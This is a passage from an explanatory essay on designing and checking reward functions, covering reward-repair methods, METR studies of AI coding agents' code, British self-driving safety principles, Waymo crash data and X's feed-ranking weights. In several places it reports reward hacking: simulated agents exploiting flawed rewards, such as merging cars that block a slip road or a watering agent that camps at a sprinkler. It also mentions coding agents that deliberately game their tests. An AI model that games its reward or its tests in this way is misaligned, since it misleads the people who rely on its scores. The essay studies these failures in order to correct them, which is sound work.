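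The same paper points out that nobody has proved that a reward which ranks existing runs well will also produce agents that people prefer. Training searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, which may look nothing like the runs that people ranked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an example from a tomato-watering game. An algorithm learned a reward from about 1,800 comparisons, in many of which the better run visited more tomato squares. The learned reward gave points for every visit, while the true reward counted only the first visit to each plant, so the agent stayed at a single tomato. To catch this, a designer would have needed to include a run in which the agent stood still beside one plant.

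### Tests with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. They recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and used Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent tries to go as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners.

Participants reviewed a ranking of 12 runs that they believed came from a domain expert, then chose between pairs of reward functions. Each participant worked under three conditions: seeing the two formulas alone, the formulas with their coefficients, and the formulas and coefficients with a chart of where the rankings differed. The researchers trained agents on all the rewards to establish which one in each pair was better.

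| | Formulas alone | With coefficient | With coefficient and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Participants also worked faster on average with the coefficient, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The timings excluded the work of ranking the runs. Three participants chose correctly every time from the formulas alone, and two least liked having the coefficient without the chart, because it gave too little detail.

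The improvement in choices is large, but the test favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own score, which also determined which reward was better. A real expert would be less consistent and might care about other things. The choices were also fairly easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward produced agents that averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger by the end of training, while the other's agents averaged about 30 to 52. The study therefore doesn't show whether the coefficient can identify the better of two reasonable rewards.

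In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners had a harder task. They tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. This time a person, one of the researchers, had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Five participants saw only the return of each run, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

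Agents trained on rewards from participants who had the coefficient touched the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it. Participants with the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), but the study had very few participants. The average and standard error for the group without the coefficient, both 0.20, imply that one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more successful reward among those four would have doubled the group's average.

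Tuning was still laborious. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore developed Soft-TAC, which replaces the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth curve so that an algorithm can adjust the reward to raise the score. In three standard simulated tasks, rewards learned this way did at least as well as those learned with the usual method for fitting preferences. A designer who uses the coefficient as a target, by hand or by algorithm, should keep back some ranked pairs for a final check, because a high score may only mean that the weights fit the pairs used for tuning.

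### When the true reward is known

Other measures, such as the one Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, compare two reward functions directly, without training a system. As Muslimani and colleagues explain, that measure needs a known true reward as the standard, and a designer who had one would usually train on it. Such measures are useful in laboratory benchmarks, where researchers know the true reward and want to see how closely a learning method recovers it. Designers can also use them to check a modified version of a reward that people already trust.

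The coefficient also works when the ranking comes from a known reward instead of from people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it this way to compare five learning methods on three simulated bodies. The paper's own method scored highest on two of the bodies, with 0.72 and 0.63. On the third, it scored 0.60, while the best method scored 0.88.

### Tuning by trial and error

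Most designers test a reward by training on it. They write a formula, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the formula until they are satisfied. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

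Testing a reward by training an agent can help designers find one that the agent learns from quickly, and watching the trained agent can expose a loophole that nobody imagined. But good behaviour may depend on the learning algorithm as much as on the reward, and the designer can't tell which of them produced it.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions in the Hungry-Thirsty game and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then repeated the training with a different learning rate, which sets how far each experience changes the agent. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.11. Changing how much later rewards counted gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Comparing four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

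Some of this scatter must be chance, since each score was an average of only 10 training runs. But when Booth and colleagues retrained agents many more times on the rewards with the largest differences, those differences remained. A reward that works well in one set-up can therefore fail in another. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often change the set-up after choosing a reward, by training for longer.

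Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for the game. The researchers called the participants experts, though the group included 7 advanced undergraduates as well as 17 PhD students. Each had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants thought aloud, and the ten whose agents performed best earned a $10 bonus.

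The participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. For 53% of them, the final reward was wrong in at least one layout of the game, so even a perfect learner would have been hungry more often than necessary. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

The main cause was that participants tended to judge each situation separately. Most (83%) reasoned roughly that being fed and not thirsty is best, so it should get the highest number, and being hungry and thirsty is worst, so it should get the lowest. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these sensible-looking numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever.

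A rough sum shows why. An agent at the food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns about 10 points. In the hardest layout, the walk to the water takes nine steps at −1 point each, which cancels nearly all of that gain. Staying at the water earns up to 0.3 points a step without any walking. The designer would catch this mistake with the ranking test, which requires adding up the points for a whole run and comparing a run that only drinks with one that eats.

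Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants "overfit" their rewards. This figure covers the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. This definition of overfitting is loose because the researchers ignored the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen. The final reward may have been the best one for that set-up, so the figure shows that rewards often transfer badly to other set-ups but doesn't measure how often people chose badly for their own agent.

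Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers can tune shaping if they keep it separate from the true reward, because shaping only helps the agent learn. They can also change the true reward if they learn something new about what they want by watching the agent. For example, if an agent brakes so hard that passengers feel sick, the designer has learned that comfort matters and should add it to the reward. Lowering the true crash penalty to get a parked car moving fits neither case.

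### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Even a careful ranking test will miss behaviour that nobody thought to include, so some faults appear only after training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a more systematic way to correct them, called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It begins with the designer's reward and a reference policy, which can be a simple rule of thumb or an older system. The method repeats three steps:

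1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask people to compare its runs with the reference policy's runs.
3. Learn a correction *g* that, added to the original reward, makes the scores agree with these choices.

One test of the method simulates self-driving cars joining a motorway. The reward is the average speed of all the vehicles, and the trained cars learn to block the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway can go faster. The reference cars do merge, though not as skilfully as they could. Suppose the blocking run scores 60, the merging run scores 45, and people prefer the merging run. The method could correct the order by adding 20 points to the merging run or subtracting 20 from the blocking run. Adding points would also reward whatever the reference cars did badly, so the method favours subtracting them.

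It does this by minimising

*L*(*g*) = *L*_pref + λ₁ × average of [*g*(τ₁)² + *g*(τ₂)²] + λ₂ × average of *g*(τ_preferred)².

The first term measures how badly the corrected reward predicts people's choices. The first average covers pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and it discourages changes to either run's reward. The second average covers pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, and it discourages changes to the reward of the run people preferred. Most of the correction therefore applies to runs that the original reward scored too highly. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the method can still raise a run's score when there is enough evidence to do so.

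Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the motorway, the tomato game, a simulated pandemic and simulated insulin treatment. In each, training on the original reward led to bad behaviour. The pandemic reward, for example, left out the political downsides of lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules even when few people were ill. The researchers compared the method with learning a reward from scratch, with other ways of correcting the original, and with keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy.

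Within the number of comparisons the researchers allowed, the repaired reward matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks. In every task except the motorway, it beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin at some stage. The final policies also did better than the reference policies, so the method doesn't need a good reference policy. When the researchers used a random policy as the reference, the method still matched or beat the alternatives.

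The two averages in the formula and the reference policy both contributed. Without the averages, the corrected reward overvalued the reference policy's poor actions, and results were worse and less stable in all four tasks. The reference policy helped most clearly in the tomato game, where a sprinkler makes all the plants look watered and the original reward is high when the agent stands in it. A rival method compared only the trained agent's own runs, all of which headed for the sprinkler. It learned to reward the few tomatoes on the way and never explored the rest. This is also a reason to include a person's run in the ranking test, since people may do something useful that the system never tries.

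The researchers generated all the comparisons from the true reward, with some random error, because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much. Each round used 361 comparisons for the motorway and the tomato game, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. People could save effort by ranking the runs instead of judging every pair, since the 361 comparisons involve only 38 runs. Ranking the pandemic's 158 simulated lockdowns, each 192 steps long, would still be a lot of work. The main results also average only three training runs per method.

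A repaired reward can fail again under further training. In the insulin task, the policy eventually performed worse when training ran longer than it had while the researchers were repairing the reward. In the motorway and pandemic tasks, policies trained for longer on the repaired reward did as well or better.

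## Compare the system's work with a person's

After training, the designer can give the system real cases and compare its work with that of the person who does the job now. At the clinic, the nurse and the system could each sort the same 1,000 messages without seeing the other's decisions. Where they agree, they do equally well or badly, so only the disagreements determine which does less harm. If they disagree on 60 messages, the doctor can read just those, without knowing who made each decision.

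| | Urgent | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| System sent it on, nurse queued it | 4 | 41 |
| Nurse sent it on, system queued it | 2 | 13 |

Among these messages, the system missed 2 urgent ones and raised 41 false alarms, while the nurse missed 4 and raised 13. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the system's harm is 2 × 50 + 41 = 141 and the nurse's is 4 × 50 + 13 = 213. The system does less harm than the nurse whenever a miss is more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor learned this by reading 60 messages instead of 1,000.

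This shortcut misses urgent messages that both of them queued. To find those, the clinic would have to follow up a random sample of the queue. The comparison also covers only sorting errors, but a person's work usually has qualities that nobody thought to count. Research on software suggests how much those qualities matter.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers check code with automated tests, which run the code and compare its results with the right ones. Developers can reward an AI coding agent with a point whenever its code passes such tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment on whether code that would earn this point is good enough to use. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide which proposed changes to accept,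 or merge, had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each task.

An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the tests. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged none ready to merge. The table shows the share of changes with each problem.

| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
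|---|---|---|
| Didn't do the main job correctly | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors of formatting or style | 73% | 75% |
| Other flaws, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

All 15 changes had at least three of the five problems. One of the four that passed the tests didn't do the main job correctly, which the tests failed to detect. The other problems were about as common in the changes that passed as in those that failed, so passing the tests seems to be a poor guide to the rest of the work, though four changes is a very small sample.

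METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 changes fit to merge, and 26 minutes if the change had passed the tests. These averages imply about 48 minutes for a change that had failed. If doing the whole task by hand takes 78 minutes, a passing change saves about 52 minutes and a failing one about 30. A reward based only on the tests would give full marks to the passing change and nothing to the failing one, even though the failing one saves more than half as much time.

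The repair times are rough guesses by people who weren't the projects' maintainers. The calculation also leaves out the time a person spends reading the agent's code and working out what is wrong with it. That time may be considerable, since the earlier METR trial that supplied these 18 tasks found that experienced developers worked more slowly when they could use AI.

### What maintainers accept

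METR (2026) followed this with a larger study, in which four working maintainers from three projects judged 296 changes that five AI models had made for 95 tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of coding ability, and 265 of the changes had passed its automated tests. The maintainers also judged 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

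The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had once been good enough to merge. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automated tests. Roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

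Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, including wordy code and code that didn't follow the project's conventions. They rejected others because the changes broke another part of the program or didn't fix the original problem. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work, and thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the faults.

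The gap may have grown with newer models, as automated scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers. But this difference largely disappears if the comparison includes only the best model at each date. Maintainers accepted only a slightly larger share of changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of the rejected ones had only quality problems, an improvement that a count of merged changes would miss.

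All five models date from 2024 or 2025. In June 2026, the company Cognition published a test that scores code by whether a maintainer would merge it. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part. Those tasks are deliberately difficult, so the score doesn't estimate how often maintainers would reject ordinary work, and developers have released stronger models since.

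Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI notes that programmers write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. When maintainers in the 2026 study looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks. The larger danger for these projects was therefore code that wrongly passed.

A reward built on tests alone gives documentation and readability a weight of zero. Training will improve them only if they happen to come with correct code, and the small sample from 2025 suggests that they don't. This can happen even when the agent isn't cheating; the next section covers agents that deliberately game their tests. A designer could keep the tests and add a penalty for each minute a maintainer would need to finish the work, but someone would have to estimate those minutes thousands of times during training.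 Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper, but METR considers it an open question how well that works for qualities that tests can't measure.

### The careful and competent driver

A maintainer can judge code by reading it, but nobody can watch a car for an afternoon and tell how often it will crash. If a law requires a car to drive as safely as a person, regulators have to decide which person to compare it with and how to measure whether it is as safe.

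Parliament made this choice for Great Britain in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which they will use to decide whether a car may drive itself on public roads. According to the government's notes on the Act (UK Government, 2024), the principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". Roads must also become safer than they would be without these vehicles.

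The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* notes that the phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human driving. It describes a better driver than the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times that of an unimpaired driver, so a self-driving car that only matched the average would crash 45% more often than an unimpaired driver.

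In its draft principles, published in *Automated vehicles* (June 2026), the Department for Transport proposes that the vehicles be at least "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for machines that don't get tired. The Department replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule could delay the cars and their safety benefits. In workshops, members of the public liked the standard more once they understood that it was above average.

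Nearly all of the draft's ten principles are about how a car behaves. The car should obey traffic law, respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather and interact safely with cyclists and pedestrians. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group, so that it doesn't make passengers safer by putting pedestrians in more danger.

The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it mainly because the data would arrive too late. For example, human drivers in the American cities where Waymo runs its robotaxis have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If a new fleet were only as safe as these drivers, its chance of driving *m* million miles without such a crash would be *e*^(−0.21*m*). That chance falls below 5% only after about 14 million miles. A trial with 50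 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need almost eight years to cover that distance, even if it had no serious crashes.

Judging behaviour avoids the wait but relies on the Department for Transport's expectation that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars will collectively be as safe as such drivers. A car could pass every driving examination and still have a rare fault that no examiner saw. Ministers will therefore also have to publish a report each year on how safely the cars have driven.

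The principles are better suited to testing a car than to rewarding one, because a taxi that earned a point for every signal could change lanes needlessly to collect points. An examiner can judge whether the car signalled when other drivers needed to know.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. The trade association techUK writes in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the Department will analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. techUK supports the proposed standard but wants more guidance on how officials will apply it.

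### Robotaxi crash rates

In the United States, enough driverless taxis are on the road to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
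| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for the same cities. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%, so most of the difference would remain.

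The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars had about 3, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With a count that small, Waymo's long-run average could be as high as about 9 crashes over that distance, and the lower count could be due to chance. An average of 9 would still be roughly 85% below the human benchmark.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, made its own comparison with data from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless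 miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the study had few miles to analyze. IIHS used an independent method but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage data.

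These results apply to one company. Other operators must report crashes but don't have to publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is still no standard way to compare safety claims. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, says that reading crash reports by hand won't be practical as fleets grow.

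### Objections to the crash comparison

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat. Airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries did, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

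Waymo's figures cover only city streets, and the IIHS study also had no driverless freeway travel. Freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Leaving freeways out of both the human and the driverless data keeps the comparison fair for city streets, but the results can't be extended to freeways, or to snow, which these cities rarely get. Waymo also says its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone.

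For the British standard, the most important objection is that the benchmark includes every driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for alert, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. To match Waymo's cars, alert, sober drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. In the invented example above, unimpaired drivers had only 31% fewer. Waymo's cars would probably meet the careful-and-competent standard on these streets, although the real figure for careful drivers is unknown.

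A robotaxi may also prevent many ordinary crashes while causing some that a person would have avoided. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) argues that we don't yet know which is safer and describes several such failures. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the failures matter only relative to the harm the cars prevent, and that by many measures Waymo's cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do. The reply is convincing about overall safety, at least for Waymo, but a designer still has reason to study each unusual failure because it may point to something missing from the reward.

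### Blind comparison of professional work

Most professional work can't be measured by counting something like crashes. A lawyer's memo or an engineer's report can be better or worse in dozens of ways, and others in the same profession are best able to judge it. In the usual test, an expert and a system get the same brief and files. The tester removes names and other clues to the source, and another expert picks the better piece of work or calls it a tie. OpenAI's GDPval applies this method to tasks from many occupations, using documents, spreadsheets and other work products.

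The result depends on how the tester counts ties. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, judges prefer the system's work 30 times, prefer the expert's 50 times and call 20 ties. The judges preferred the expert's work more often, yet the system "wins or ties" half the time, which sounds like equality. Counting each tie as half a win gives the system 40%, and a score below 50% means the expert did better overall.

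A win rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing work was. A system could write a slightly clearer memo than a person 90 times out of 100 and invent a court case in the other 10. It would score 90%, but a law firm might refuse to use it. The judges should record serious faults as well as their preference, so the designer can weigh those faults as the clinic weighs its misses.

Human work needs the same test as the system's. The maintainers in METR's study turned down 32% of changes that their own projects had once accepted, so a model with a 60% acceptance rate would have been only 8 points below the human level. When judges compare work in pairs, a tester can include some pairs where experts wrote both pieces, without telling the judges. The results will show how often judges prefer one competent professional's work to another's, and how consistently.

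Even when the source is hidden, judges may recognise a model's style or favour longer answers, as raters and graders often do. The tasks are also neater than real work. Somebody has already written the brief and gathered the files, whereas a professional often has to find out what the client needs and revise the work after the client complains. METR suspects that its lesson about coding scores also applies to GDPval-AA, a version of the GDPval test. To find out whether a system will help, a designer should also measure how long people take to correct its work and how often they miss a mistake.

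### When human practice is the wrong standard

Each of these comparisons treats a person's work as the measure, but people make mistakes too. According to a figure cited by the Department for Transport, human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. People also disagree, as the maintainers and the doctors who graded HealthBench answers did. Members of a profession can also share a bias. The American health systems described earlier spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a system that matched their practice exactly would have kept the inequality.

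Human practice works better as a minimum than as a target. Passengers want a self-driving taxi to drive better than a person, and the Department for Transport cites research by DG Cities which found that a standard above "careful and competent" could increase public support considerably. Some human customs may exist only because people have limited memories and type slowly. METR raises the possibility that documentation and tidy code will matter less when AI agents do most of the programming, though it thinks this somewhat unlikely because large projects benefit from both.

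Departing from human practice seems right for speed limits. Drivers in many places routinely break them, so a car trained to copy the traffic would too. Waymo says it designs its cars to keep to the limit. One objection, also raised in the British consultation, is that a slower car leads others to run into it or drive aggressively. But *Rise of the machines* reports that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers, and that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. The data can't separate the effect of speed from that of faster reactions or constant attention, but they give no sign that obeying the limit made the cars easy to hit.

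On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Bloomberg notes that a person at the wheel of the robotaxi would probably have stopped immediately. The robotaxi instead rolled 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian. Cruise later paid a settlement of about $10 million, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

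Moving out of traffic after a collision is usually sensible, since a stationary car can cause another crash, but a human driver would stay put because somebody might be under the car. A designer can learn from both cases by listing the situations in which the system and a person act differently and asking people why they act as they do. If they are avoiding a harm that the reward leaves out, the reward needs a new term, but if they speed only because everyone else does, the system can go on behaving differently.

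The designer should examine rare situations most closely. Most drivers will never have a pedestrian under their car, so a comparison of ordinary trips would not have exposed the Cruise fault. A simulation could have included this situation if somebody had thought of it.

### When nobody can do or judge the task

AI can now do some tasks that no human can do, so Lovejoy's 2018 claim to the contrary, made about Google Clips, no longer holds. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences more accurately than anyone could by hand. Its designers had no human expert to copy, but they had shapes that biologists had measured in the laboratory, and biologists could check new predictions in the same way.

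Measuring the result is the best replacement for a human standard when the result becomes known later. The clinic can find out which patients became seriously ill, and a regulator can count crashes. No one needs to understand how the system reached its decision. But the measurement comes after the harm, and rare harms take a very long time to count. Outcomes can also mislead when the system affects who gets measured. If the clinic only follows up patients whose messages reached the doctor, it will never learn about the urgent messages the system missed.

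Developers can make this comparison earlier by using simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The later figures from real streets broadly agree, which gives some support to the method. But Waymo ran these simulations itself, and the results depend on how realistically they reproduce the other driver.

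Another approach is to divide the task into parts that people can judge. The British principles are meant to work this way, since an examiner can see whether a car gives a cyclist enough room but can't see its crash rate. International rules that could take effect in early 2027 would also require a safety case, a structured argument that sets out the manufacturer's claims about the car and the evidence for each. An inspector can check every step of this argument, but it may still omit an important danger. Nobody yet knows how well either method predicts crashes across a large fleet.

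Some work, such as a long technical argument in a new field, has no outcome to measure and no parts that a layperson can follow. Researchers have proposed using a second AI model to help the human judge, either by checking the first model's answer for errors or by arguing against it. The judge might then recognise a mistake they could not have found alone, but a fluent objection might also persuade them that a correct answer is wrong.

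Letting a model do all the judging is even cheaper, but a weak judge may reward bad answers, as in the earlier rubric experiments. A designer can test a judge on questions it can't answer but somebody else can. Good results are encouraging but don't guarantee that the judge will be right about questions nobody can answer.

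## Recognise a reward that fails its users, and correct it

Some faults in a reward appear only after release, when a system has served thousands or millions of people. Until then the product can look successful, because its developers often measure success by the same quantity they rewarded. Obermeyer and colleagues compared hospital software's scores with patients' illnesses as well as their costs, and discovered that the software was passing over sick Black patients. Similar checks have exposed faults in social media feeds that reward engagement, a chatbot trained partly on users' approval, and coding agents trained to pass tests.

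### The weights behind a social media feed

On 31 March 2023, Twitter, now X, published the formula that ranks posts in its users' feeds. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that no major platform had published its formula before. Software predicts how likely a reader is to take actions such as liking, replying to or reporting a post. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, and posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed. It works as the feed's reward function, scoring each post on what the reader will probably do next.

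X has since rebuilt the software. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the version released in January 2026 removed every hand-made feature and used a model based on the chatbot Grok to make the predictions. The weights are still explicit settings, and X published the new ones in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

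| What the reader does | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, and the author responds | 75 | not listed |
| Copies the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| Replies | 13.5 | 5 |
| Follows the author | not listed | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Presses "not interested" | −74 | −43 |
| Mutes the author | −74 | −59 |
| Blocks the author | −74 | −31 |
| Reports the post | −369 | −234 |

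The 2026 figures and the 2023 figures for replies come from Social Media Today. The negative figures for 2023 come from *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a guide by the marketing company Tweet Hunter. The 2023 figures for likes and reposts follow from CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?*. This early reading put a reply at 27 reposts instead of 13.5, possibly because Twitter changed the file soon after publishing it.

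In Twitter's 2023 ranking formula, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and 150 times as much if the author responded. The "not interested" button was the formula's closest measure of whether readers valued a post. Narayanan welcomed the button's heavy weight because readers could use it to improve their own feeds, though he would have preferred clearer controls.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code, explains that the weight on reports applies to the chance that a particular reader will report the post, however many other people have reported it. Many people misread this after the August release, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are also so rare that a small weight on them would hardly affect the ranking. To see what a weight does, a designer has to multiply it by a realistic probability.

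Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. Another post, from a stranger, insults the party she votes for. She has a 2% chance of liking it, a 5% chance of replying and a 1 in 5,000 chance of reporting it. If nothing else counts, the scores are:

| | 2023 weights | August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.1 + 0.135 = 0.24 | 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
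| Stranger's insult | 0.01 + 0.675 − 0.074 = 0.61 | 0.01 + 0.25 − 0.047 = 0.21 |

The insult ranks first in both years, although she is ten times as likely to like the photo. X now also cuts the scores of strangers' posts by a quarter, which lowers the insult's score to 0.16, still just above the photo's. The formula gives an angry reply as many points as a friendly one.

### What readers said they wanted

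Narayanan points out that nobody can tell from the code alone which kinds of post a feed promotes. That also depends on the trained models, which Twitter kept private to protect its users, and on how people respond to what they see. Researchers therefore have to look at real feeds.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its weights. They recruited 806 American users and collected, through each user's browser, the first ten posts in the user's personalised feed. They also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them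 posts like each one.

The next table shows how the personalised feed differed from the newest posts. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings usually vary.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger that the author expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
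| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the personalised feed overall, but they liked its political posts less than the ones they would have seen in date order. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the personalised feed, so a team that measured success by time spent would have missed the problem.

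The effects on opinion may not last, since the ratings describe how people felt just after reading a post. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months. The participants in Milli and colleagues' own study were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

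A more recent study of X found a similar gap by a different method. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 users filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the personalised feed than posts that matched them. Ziv Epstein, who led the study, attributes this partly to replies. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that replies make up less than 7% of interactions but count for much more than likes. Democrats saw more of this material, but the reason is unclear, according to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

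### When people's answers mislead

One correction is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the 20 or so posts that each participant had rated, picking the ten rated highest and breaking ties at random. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

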